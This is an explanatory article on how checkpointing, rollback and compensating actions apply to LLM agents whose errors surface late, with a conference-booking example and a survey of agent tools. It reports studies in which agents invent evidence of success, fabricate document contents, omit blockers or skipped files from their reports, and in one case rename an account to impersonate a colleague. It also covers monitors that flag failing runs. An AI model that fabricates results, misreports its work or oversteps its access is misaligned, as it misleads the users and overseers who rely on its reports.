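# Rollback, checkpointing and compensating actions when AI agent errors are found late

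## Late-discovered errors and the state an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. People now use agents to edit code, plan events, buy things and write to customers, and they seldom check each action as it happens. An agent can therefore make an early mistake that no one notices and keep building on it until a later event exposes it. By then the agent may have changed files, paid money and sent messages.

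Checkpointing, rollback and compensating actions are ways to deal with the aftermath of an error. Checkpointing saves copies of state during the work. Rollback restores one of those copies and discards later changes. A compensating action offsets something already finished, as a refund offsets a payment. Engineers developed all three for databases and fault-tolerant computers decades before language models could act, and they relied on assumptions about errors that often don't hold for agents.

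### How an agent works and where its state lives

The language model keeps nothing between calls. Ordinary software called the harness builds the model's input text, carries out the action named in the model's reply (run a command, open a page, send a message), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each turn of this loop is a step, consisting of some reasoning, one action and its result. A run is the whole sequence of steps on one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes a run as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, where x is a state, a an action and o the result that the agent observes. The state covers both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent sees only part of it.

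Recovery depends heavily on where the state an agent leaves behind is stored, because the owner of each location decides who can restore it. Some of it is in the context, the text the model reads at a given step, which includes its earlier reasoning and tool results. Some is in persistent memory, the notes the agent stores outside the context and reads again in later steps or sessions. Some is in files and running programs under the agent's control. The rest is in systems that belong to other people, such as a hotel's reservation database, a bank's ledger or a stranger's inbox. A change that an action makes outside the agent's own state is called a side effect.

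*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes epistemic state (context, beliefs, accumulated information) from world state. The harness can always roll back epistemic state by cutting the text off at an earlier point, whereas world state can be rolled back only as far as the particular actions allow. The distinction is sound, but cutting off the context leaves notes in persistent memory unchanged. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, also count task ledgers, permissions, credentials and open commitments as persistent state. Across the 435 works they surveyed, they found more effort going into accumulating and retrieving such state than into recovering it.

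Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the message changed the outside world. Returning the agent's context to an earlier step would not have corrected the account's name, which was stored outside that context.

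### The running example

The following sections use one invented example. A committee has reserved a hall for a conference and asks an agent to arrange the rest. The brief gives the date as "03/04", which means 4 March because the committee writes the month first.

| Step | What happens | Where the change sits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The agent reads "03/04" as 3 April | Context |
| 10 | It saves 3 April as the conference date | Persistent memory |
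| 12 | It enters 3 April in the planning spreadsheet | A file it shares with the committee |
| 20 | It books a hotel for 3 April | The hotel's reservation system |
| 24 | It pays the hotel a deposit | The hotel's and the bank's accounts |
| 30 | It emails the date to 200 attendees | 200 inboxes |
| 45 | It reads a reply from the venue, which gives the date as 4 March | Context |

The steps in between contain other work, much of it sound whatever the date, such as reading the submitted abstracts and drafting a list of speakers. Every action in the table succeeds. The spreadsheet accepts the entry, the hotel has rooms, the payment clears and the mail server delivers all 200 messages. The onset of the error, the step at which it enters the run, is step 8. Its detection latency, the distance from onset to discovery, is 37 steps. (The next section takes up how long real errors stay hidden.)

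### Faults, errors and failures

In dependable computing, "fault", "error" and "failure" have distinct meanings, though people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

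In the running example, the error is the value "3 April", which appears first in the context, then in memory and in the spreadsheet. Each copy can produce more copies. The failure begins when the wrong value reaches someone who relies on the agent's work, which happens to the committee when it opens the spreadsheet and to the attendees at step 30. The fault is harder to identify, because one person may blame the ambiguous brief and another may blame the agent for not asking about it. The definition allows for this disagreement by calling a fault the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause.

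Faults, errors and failures each need a different repair. Rewriting the brief as "4 March" removes a fault but leaves every copy of the error in place. Correcting the spreadsheet removes one copy of the error but doesn't help attendees who have already read the email. An error can also disappear without causing a failure, as the spreadsheet's copy would have if the committee had overwritten the cell at step 13, before anyone read it. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent until something signals its presence, so the wrong date is latent from step 8 to step 45.

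### Crashes and semantic errors

When a program crashes, it stops, and other software can detect that it has stopped. A semantic error is a well-formed action or belief that is wrong for the task but raises no alarm. "Belief" here means only a statement in the context or memory on which later actions depend. If an agent books a hotel for 3 April when the task requires another date, the booking software will normally accept it.

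Classical recovery theory developed around an idealised kind of crash. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible, and ask how to build machines that behave this way with high probability. The model is attractive because if a machine always stops before it does damage, whatever it saved beforehand is trustworthy, and the newest checkpoint is the best one to return to. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, adopt this model and explicitly exclude failures that do not fit it.

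If an agent misreads a date as "3 April" before step 40, a checkpoint from step 40 will preserve the mistake in both context and memory, and restoring the checkpoint will restore the mistake. Integrity checks do not help, because they test whether a stored item is intact, and as Wang and colleagues point out, an intact item in an agent's state can still be wrong.

In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several cooperating agents, about 75% of failures were quiet errors, meaning answers that looked plausible but left out what the task required or got a fact wrong. Nearly all the rest were exceptions, timeouts and empty outputs. The models were small ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the exact share is a poor guide to current systems. But stronger models also make quiet errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*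 (2026) tested three frontier models on runs in which an API failed without reporting it. With no safeguard in the harness, the models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of those runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate.

Agents also make obvious failures hard to notice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents from eight weeks of running an agent system in production. In four of them, a model turned material in its context, such as error logs or stale alerts, into confident, false reports for the user, including announcements of software releases that did not exist. The paper calls this "fail-plausible". The harness can also hide a failure without the model's involvement. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs from a public collection called Who&When and found that in 26 of them a content filter at the model provider had killed the coordinating agent, after which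 the harness issued a final answer that no agent had written. These were ordinary crashes, which classical methods handle well, but the signal was lost before it reached anyone.

### Backward and forward recovery

*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) describes backward and forward error recovery as the two ways to handle a detected error. Backward recovery returns the system to an earlier state that its operators hope is free of error, and continues from there. Forward recovery tries to correct the current, faulty state.

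Backward recovery doesn't require anyone to know what went wrong or how far the damage spread, provided the saved state predates the error. But it undoes everything since the recovery point, including the correct work. If the harness returns the conference agent to step 7, the speaker list is lost too. Forward recovery keeps the speaker list, but someone must find every place the wrong date has reached. If the agent corrects the spreadsheet and rebooks the hotel but overlooks the note from step 10, it will read "3 April" again in its next session.

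Returning to an earlier state and trying again works well against what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive faults, whose triggering conditions are hard to reproduce, because the trigger has usually gone by the second attempt. It works badly against solid faults, which the same conditions set off every time. This limitation is worse for agents than for the machines Randell and colleagues had in mind. If an agent misread "03/04" in its brief as a date in April, the brief still contains "03/04" after the rollback, and a model that reads it afresh may well choose April again.

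Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error entered would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have replayed. A language model made these judgements by reading the logs, and nobody reran the tasks, so the split is rough. Even so, rollback seems unlikely to be a complete remedy.

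Some actions cannot be rolled back. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot take back the notes it has dispensed. Their field calls this the output commit problem, and one response is to hold actions back until someone has checked them. Randell and colleagues describe another response, compensation, which they class as a form of forward recovery: the system sends new information to correct what it sent before. In their example, a stock-control database receives a false message that some items have left the warehouse, and a second message corrects the count by recording the arrival of fictitious replacements. This is probably not enough if the database has meanwhile recalculated its ideal stock levels or issued purchase orders. Later work on databases built long tasks, called sagas, out of parts that each have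 a compensating action ready.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The available direction depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* defines three classes of action. Let exec(a) be the change that action a makes to the world. The action is reversible if there is another action a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = id, that is, doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such action exists or its cost is prohibitive. Actions that only read, such as opening a web page, change nothing and need no recovery. Classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, defines reversibility slightly more broadly, since it allows a sequence of actions to restore the original state.

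*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives everyday examples. Clearing a draft text field is reversible. A mistaken notification is compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Deleting an account's archives is irreversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact reversal: a full record of the prior state must exist, the party undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The spreadsheet in the running example probably meets the first requirement through its version history, and the agent has permission to edit. But if a committee member has copied "3 April" into a letter to a sponsor, restoring the cell does not correct the letter. Restoring the whole file is also unsafe. In the paper's tests, putting back a complete saved copy erased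 edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

An action's class therefore depends on the moment and the people involved, and it usually gets worse with time. If the hotel allows free cancellation for a week, the booking at step 20 is easy to compensate during that week and expensive to compensate afterwards. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as irreversible, yet a deposit that the hotel is willing to refund is compensable in the ordinary sense of the word. Much of the damage from a late discovery comes from this change over time. If the same mistake had been found at step 13, it would have involved no outside party except perhaps a committee member who had the spreadsheet open.

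The boundaries between classes are also open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, R0 to R4, and put 333 in R0, the class for read-only calls. Of the remaining 203, only 31 went into the class that requires exact restoration, while 115 went into the most severe. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, the new rating matched the old one for 75 and was higher for 67. *Task-State Governance* would count the email at step 30 as compensable, since a correction can follow, but Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in their most severe class, even where the sender can delete the message. For a wrong date, the more lenient reading has some merit, because most of the harm lies in what attendees believe and a correction can change that, although it cannot refund a train ticket for 3 April.

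### What recovery has to achieve at step 45

When the venue's reply arrives, recovery has a good deal to do, and no single mechanism does all of it:

- Trace the contradiction to step 8. The email, the booking and the memory note all conflict with the reply too, and any of them could pass for the origin.
- Remove the wrong date from the context and from persistent memory, including any summary that repeats "3 April" without the original "03/04" beside it.
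- Establish 4 March firmly enough that the agent does not misread the brief a second time.
- Correct the spreadsheet without erasing what the committee has entered since step 12.
- Cancel the hotel booking, get the deposit back if the hotel's terms allow it, and book and pay for 4 March exactly once.
- Reach 200 people with the right date, some of whom have already made plans.
- Keep the speaker list and everything else that never depended on the date.
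- Tell the committee plainly what nobody can put right, such as a forfeited deposit.

Some of these demands conflict. The quickest way to clean the context is to return to step 7, but that also deletes the agent's record of having booked and paid for a hotel. Elnozahy and colleagues quote a general test, under which a system has recovered correctly if its internal state agrees with what outsiders saw it do before the failure. An agent returned to step 7 fails this test because its context contains no booking, while the hotel has a reservation and a deposit.

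## How long agent errors stay hidden

In the running example, 37 steps separate the misread date from the venue's reply. Real errors can stay hidden much longer. Wang and colleagues examined 88 failed runs and found that visible symptoms appeared an average of 18 steps after the original error, and as many as 126 steps after it.

### When coding agents go wrong and when it shows

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed timings, which cover agents that write and run software through a command line. The researchers collected runs of seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public test set in which a program checks the final state of an isolated machine. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole run independently and settled the labels.

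The labels mark three steps. The decisive error is the one judged in hindsight to have determined the failure, and it may not be the run's first error. Lock-in is the step after which the agent never recovered. The first observable sign is the first output that exposes the problem, if any does. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7 and lock-in by about step 12. Among runs with an observable sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way in.

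An agent usually has fewer steps to recover than the five those medians might suggest. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from decisive error to lock-in within each run and found a median of one step. About 39% of decisive errors locked in immediately. The two calculations disagree because some runs stayed recoverable for much longer, including 239 that did so for more than ten steps.

Lock-in means only that this agent did not recover. Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't show recovery was impossible. Since the tasks ran on isolated machines, a harness with a checkpoint from before the decisive error could presumably have restored the files at any later point. The one-step window is therefore some evidence of how quickly agents lose the ability to recover on their own, but little evidence of how long a rollback from outside would have worked.

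In one of the runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository's folder and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, probably because the search had found no repository, in which case the shell stays in the current directory and reports no error. The agent assumed the command had worked. By step 6 it had settled on this assumption, and from step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory without getting an error message. At step 23, 21 steps after the mistake, it tried to add its work to the repository, and git, the version-control program, returned the error "not a git repository".

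Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch such errors during a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, cut off at various points, and asked whether each run had already locked in. The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, and it falsely flagged 2% to 3% of the early excerpts from successful runs. But it caught 18.2% of locked-in cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in. A harness could reasonably stop a run on such an alarm, but could not treat the absence of one as evidence that the run was sound.

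Giving the monitor the requirements helped most with errors that look normal from the outside. Its detection rate rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had ignored a stated requirement, but only from 38% to 42% when something in the environment had blocked the agent and the trouble already showed in its behaviour. In the conference example, even the requirements might not help. A monitor with the brief would see "03/04" beside a booking for 3 April, and these agree if the day comes first. It would also need to be told that the committee writes the month first.

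### Newer models and longer tasks

All seven models in that study date from 2025. The best newer timings are for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six of these agents, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, on long office tasks that used up to 17 applications. They built the tasks so that they knew the correct value at each stage in advance, which let them trace a failure back to the step where the agent's own work first departed from those values. Human annotators checked the results.

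Of 619 labelled failures, 602 had an error that became visible before the recording ended. The median delay before the error became visible was 17 steps. In 361 of the 602, the evidence first appeared at the final step of the run. Kimi-K3, for instance, had to place a user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on until step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished.

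The longer delay doesn't show that newer models' errors are harder to spot, because these tasks were also longer, at about 60 steps on average. The medians probably describe mostly the three weaker agents. Hu and colleagues turned the failures into 2,250 test states, and only 383 of them came from the three strongest models, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

An agent's error can stay hidden for most of a run even when the run contains evidence against it. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where they could measure when the error and symptom occurred, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or observation before the failure contradicted the error, and in 32 of those 68, that evidence was already present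 when the error entered.

Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. In one of these, an agent assigned to check distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The running example is therefore optimistic in assuming that the agent will notice the conflict when the venue's reply arrives at step 45.

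Noticing errors did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and a response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses removed the faulty state completely, and four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form. The sample overstates how often recovery fails because it contains only failed runs, and an agent that had removed the faulty state would probably have succeeded and been excluded. In 71% of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

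As the previous section reported, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In four of the others, the error had spread to state that several agents shared, which restoring one agent doesn't fix. Even in the 35, someone has to know that a restore is needed and where to restore to, and checkpoints don't provide that information. Finding the faulty step is itself a hard problem. In Wang and colleagues' assessment, checkpointing would have both detected the error and reached the affected state in one run, compared with 70 for an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent passed over.

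There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the annotator was a language model, and no person checked a sample of its records. The researchers did compare its results with existing human labels for the decisive step in the 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs. The annotator placed the origin earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is legitimate, since an origin can precede the step that people regard as decisive, but there is no way to tell how much. Second, no agent changed a shared or third-party system in 92 of the 95 runs, so 35 is probably too high for agents that pay deposits and send email, like the one in the conference example.

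### Why errors stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of them, the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that would have prevented the error. Lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. The most common specific cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings.

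An agent's false premises are hard to detect because its later steps are consistent with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a folder at a particular place in the file system and set rules for who could use it. It tried to run its command through `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, and got an error that no such program existed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, although it was apparently already working as administrator and didn't need `sudo`. It created the folder in its home directory instead. It then checked the access rules on this wrong folder and found them correct. The check couldn't reveal the mistake because it relied on the same false premise.

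The misread date stays hidden in the same way. A hotel search for 3 April returns rooms for 3 April, and the confirmation repeats the date the agent supplied, so it matches the agent's spreadsheet. Only a source that has the date independently, such as the venue, can show the error.

Errors also stay hidden because agents overlook evidence of them. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful coding runs and 72% of failed ones, but 92% of the successful runs contained a response to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The type of signal matters too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan (2026) that planted faults in agents' tools. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

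Some agents then hide the error by claiming success on invented evidence, as happened in 26% of the failed coding runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in, and they conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause. That holds for claims of success, but invented facts can also cause failures. Wang and colleagues traced 25 of the 95 failures they studied to an invented fact, result or check, and Hu and colleagues give fabricated data as the root cause of 9.1% of theirs. In one of these failures, GPT 5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and sent an email with an invented work plan, list of collaborators and deadline.

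An agent's report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced these omissions substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". The problem is not limited to OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Smyth and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Omissions from the final report are especially harmful for recovery because that report may be all the user reads. In that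 case, the error outlasts the run and takes days rather than steps to detect.

### Noticing an inherited error

Hu and colleagues tested how often an agent notices its own mistake when it looks back at its work. They replayed each failed run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, then handed control back to the same model with the history but no warning. Experts had first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each state contained exactly one. The agent counted as aware if it expressed doubt about the earlier work in its first three pieces of reasoning.

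The highest awareness rate was 44.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8 five steps after the root cause. No other agent reached 33% at any distance from the root cause. Skill at the tasks poorly predicted whether an agent would notice its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the source tasks when it started afresh with three attempts at each, but it noticed only 7.8% to 18.5% of its own errors.

The test is demanding because Hu and colleagues always placed the takeover point at or before the step where the error became explicit in the original run, so an agent had to doubt work that still looked sound. An agent that first noticed the error at its tenth step would not count as aware. Still, the conference agent is in the same position for most of its run. From step 12 to step 44, nothing it sees contradicts 3 April, and only deliberately rechecking the brief would raise a doubt.

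Runs succeeded only slightly more often when the agent noticed the inherited error (15.6%) than when it did not (12.2%), averaged over the six agents. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files or records unchanged, or repaired only some of the consequences. With three attempts at each state, the best completion rate for any agent at any distance was 25.5%.

As an agent gets further from an error, it may become more likely to notice the error but less able to repair it. Between 20 and 25 steps after the root cause, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. The harness keeps only the latest 20 screenshots, so by 25 steps the screenshot of the original mistake is no longer in the context. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent sees more symptoms but can no longer see their cause. The explanation is plausible, and every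 agent that had completed any tasks at 20 steps did worse at 25. But only 69 test states came from GPT 5.5 across all six distances, about a dozen for each, so a few different outcomes would change its figures.

Training improved error detection more than repair. After Hu and colleagues trained one of the smaller models on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, its awareness of its own errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its completion rate rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) starts from working computer-use runs, disturbs them partway through, and counts an agent as recovered if replaying the rest of the original actions from the state the agent repaired gives the original outcome. It also finds that current agents lack both the tendency and the ability to recover unaided.

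In Zhao and colleagues' data on coding agents, only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after locking in. In 24%, the agent recognised that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing for a median of 21 more steps. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones twelve, which suggests that a harness might limit repair attempts and step in when the agent exceeds the limit.

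### How the recovery rate drives survival

A common estimate of reliability multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. If each probability is 0.99, the chance that a whole run is correct falls below one half at 69 steps. This estimate treats every error as fatal, but many are not. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that could still be corrected) or permanently failed.

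At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays as it is. If c and x are the probabilities that the run is clean or contaminated after t steps, then one step later they are

c′ = (1 − q)c + r·x

x′ = q·c + (1 − r − b)x

and whatever is missing from their sum is the probability of failure. Wang and colleagues choose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration. Take r = 0.25 and a run that starts clean. After one step it is clean with probability 0.97 and contaminated with probability 0.03. After two steps the figures are about 0.948 and 0.050, and the first 0.0015 has moved to failure. Repeating the calculation 100 times for several values of r gives:

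| Recovery rate r | Share of contaminations that end in failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 17% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 9% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The second column explains the others, because a contaminated run either gets repaired or fails, and it fails first with probability b/(r + b). Without recovery, it always fails eventually. At r = 0.05, a 5% chance of repair at each step, the two outcomes are equally likely and survival rises from 0.11 to 0.31. In this model, halving the error rate q to 0.015 without any recovery gives the same survival. Further increases in r help less and less, because a run that is already repaired quickly has little left to gain.

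Recovery requires both noticing and repairing, so r is roughly the probability that the agent notices contamination times the probability that it then repairs it. An agent that notices contamination in a quarter of the steps where it exists, and properly repairs one in five of the cases it notices, has an r of 0.05. If it noticed every time but never removed the faulty state, r would be zero.

The model holds its rates constant, but real rates almost certainly vary. The results at 20 and 25 steps hint that r falls as the cause gets further back. The error rate can also rise after a first mistake. Wang and colleagues cite figures for an earlier coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Both effects would make late discovery worse than the table suggests. The model also assumes that returning to a clean state loses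 no work, whereas a rollback discards good work along with bad. And r falls once an agent has acted on outside systems, as the conference agent does when it books the hotel at step 20.

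## What a checkpoint of an agent saves and what it misses

A harness can return an agent to an earlier step only if it saved the state at that step, and most tools save only part of it. An agent's state has four layers: the conversation record from which the harness builds the context, the files, the running programs, and the databases and other services the agent has changed. Each layer needs its own method of capture.

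### The conversation record

The harness already keeps the conversation as text, so this layer is the easiest to save. LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of nodes. A node might call the model or run a tool, and the nodes share a set of variables called the graph's state. According to its maker, LangChain, LangGraph saves a snapshot of this state, called a checkpoint, whenever a round of nodes finishes. A graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

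These snapshots can lag behind the agent. LangGraph's "exit" mode writes nothing until the run ends, so a crash halfway through loses all the intermediate state. In the other two modes, the agent may continue before a write has finished, so a crash can lose the newest checkpoints. Losing those hardly matters for an error found 37 steps late, because the useful checkpoint is an old one.

The bigger gap is that checkpoints don't save anything outside the graph's state. LangGraph keeps persistent memory in a separate storage system called a store, so the conference agent's note from step 10 would survive a rollback. So would any changes the agent had made to files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that LangGraph's checkpoints cannot undo a command's effects on the operating system.

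### Files

The simplest way to save a file is to copy it before changing it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this when it edits a file with one of its own editing tools.

Other coding agents use Git, which records the state of a whole project as a commit. They keep a second, hidden repository outside the project folder so that their snapshots don't clutter the project's own history. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, commits the complete project to such a repository each time the user approves a tool that modifies files, according to Google's *Checkpointing* page. Hermes Agent uses a single hidden repository for all projects, so identical files are stored only once. To keep the repository manageable, it skips files over 10 MB and directories with more than 50,000 files by default, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Docker's agent leaves out newly added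 files over 2 MiB, according to Docker's *Snapshots* page. A large dataset or video might therefore be missing from every snapshot.

Copy-on-write file systems work at a lower level. They leave old data in place and write each change somewhere else, so a snapshot only has to record which data was current at the time. DeltaBox, the system that Dong and colleagues built, stacks read-only layers of files beneath a single writable layer:

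1. To save a checkpoint, it freezes the writable layer and puts an empty one on top.
2. When the agent next changes an old file, the change goes into the new layer and the frozen copy stays as it was.
3. To restore the checkpoint, it switches back to the list of layers recorded at that point and adds a fresh writable layer.

Linux already has a layered file system of this kind, but it fixes the stack of layers at the start. Changing the stack means detaching the file system, which is impossible while an agent has files open. Dong and colleagues modified the file system so that the stack can change during use. They also run it on top of another one that copies only the 4 KB blocks an edit touches, which reduced the data written to disk per edit from 320.5 KiB to 174 KiB for files of 128 to 256 KiB.

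Copy-on-write also captures every change within its scope, whichever program made it. A tool that backs up files only when its own editor runs will miss a file that the agent changes with a shell command.

### Running programs

Some of an agent's work exists only in memory, such as a Python session with data loaded or a web server started for testing. CRIU, a Linux tool, can write a running program's memory and open files to disk and rebuild the program later, and DMTCP works similarly. The software that hosts a virtual machine can instead save the machine's entire memory, including much that the agent never touched.

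A harness that saves only files can recover lost programs by starting again and repeating every earlier action. Dong and colleagues found that restoring this way took an average of 14.2 seconds on coding tasks. Copying the files took 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its actions took the rest. For an agent that books hotels, a bigger problem is that repeating the actions could book the hotel again.

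DeltaBox avoids most of this work with fork, a standard operating-system call that duplicates a running program. The duplicate shares memory with the original until one of them changes it. After each action, DeltaBox forks the agent's program and freezes the duplicate. To restore that point, it stops the current program, switches the files back and forks the frozen duplicate. Meanwhile, CRIU writes a copy to disk in case DeltaBox later discards the duplicate to save memory. Fork doesn't work safely on a program with live network connections, so a separate program holds the connection to the language model. If the agent has several threads or has started other programs, DeltaBox skips the fork and relies on CRIU.

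### Databases and outside services

Databases can support rollback in two ways. With point-in-time recovery, an administrator loads an old backup and replays the log of changes up to a chosen moment, which returns everyone's data to that moment. With branching, the agent works on a separate version of the data and the original stays intact. *GitLake* (2026) describes a branching design for large collections of analytical data, with commits, branches and merges modelled on Git, and presents the branch as a natural place for a person to review an agent's changes. Replit, a platform for building apps with an agent, includes connected databases in its checkpoints along with code, files and conversation, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

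Both methods require control over the database, but the conference agent doesn't control the hotel's reservation system. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox undoes nothing outside its sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs. They leave remote database changes to measures such as compensating actions. Even inside the sandbox, DeltaBox does not save files outside the task's code repository, so software the agent installs elsewhere would presumably remain after a rollback.

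### Why the layers have to match

Restoring an agent to step 11 should bring back its conversation, files and running programs as they were after that step. If the conversation goes back to step 11 but the files stay as they were after step 44, the agent has a combination that never existed during the run, and its next action may rest on false assumptions.

Some tools allow this mismatch by design. Rewinding Kiro, another coding agent, starts a new conversation from the chosen turn but leaves the files on disk unchanged, according to Kiro's *Rewind* page. The conference agent would then find a date in the spreadsheet with no record of having entered it. The coding editor Cursor has the opposite mismatch. Cursor says that restoring a checkpoint reverts the files but keeps the messages, so the context still describes edits that no longer exist. Gemini CLI lets the user choose what to rewind.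 According to Google's *Rewind* page, a user who reverts only the code may have to tell the model that the files have changed.

A rollback can also leave files and running programs inconsistent with each other. Suppose an agent loads the list of attendees into a Python session, deletes 20 names by mistake and saves the file. If the harness restores the file but leaves the session running, the session still holds the shorter list and will delete the same names from the file the next time it saves. Dong and colleagues therefore treat each checkpoint as a single pair of files and memory.

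The safest time to save the files and the program together is between two steps, when the agent has finished one action and is waiting for the model to choose the next. DeltaBox saves them then and marks the checkpoint as usable only when it has both. It also restores both before letting the agent continue. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the same principle to remote services by freezing the sandbox and blocking new tool calls until the snapshot is complete.

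In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves both the conversation and the files each time the model makes a decision. When an agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it has learned, which the system adds to the restored context. They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that carried on from their current state completed 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. With both models, rewinding led to a higher final success rate than carrying on, starting again with notes from earlier attempts, or having a second model block unsafe actions.

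The agents got a lot of help in the test, however. Each task had a hidden list of checks, and after every submission the agent was told the first check it had failed. An agent that has misread a date usually gets no such message. The restore also covered only the files in the agent's workspace, which suits engineering tasks better than event planning.

Deliberately restoring the code but keeping the conversation can still be useful because it preserves the agent's record of what went wrong. The agent is most likely to be confused if nobody tells it that the files were restored, and a short note may be enough to prevent this.

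### What coding tools capture

Coding tools differ in when they save, what they restore and whose changes they cover. The table is based on their makers' documentation and, for Cursor, also on a support reply.

| Tool | When it saves | Conversation after a restore | Changes made by shell commands | Changes made by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | User chooses whether to rewind it | Not tracked | Most subagent edits and outside edits not restored |
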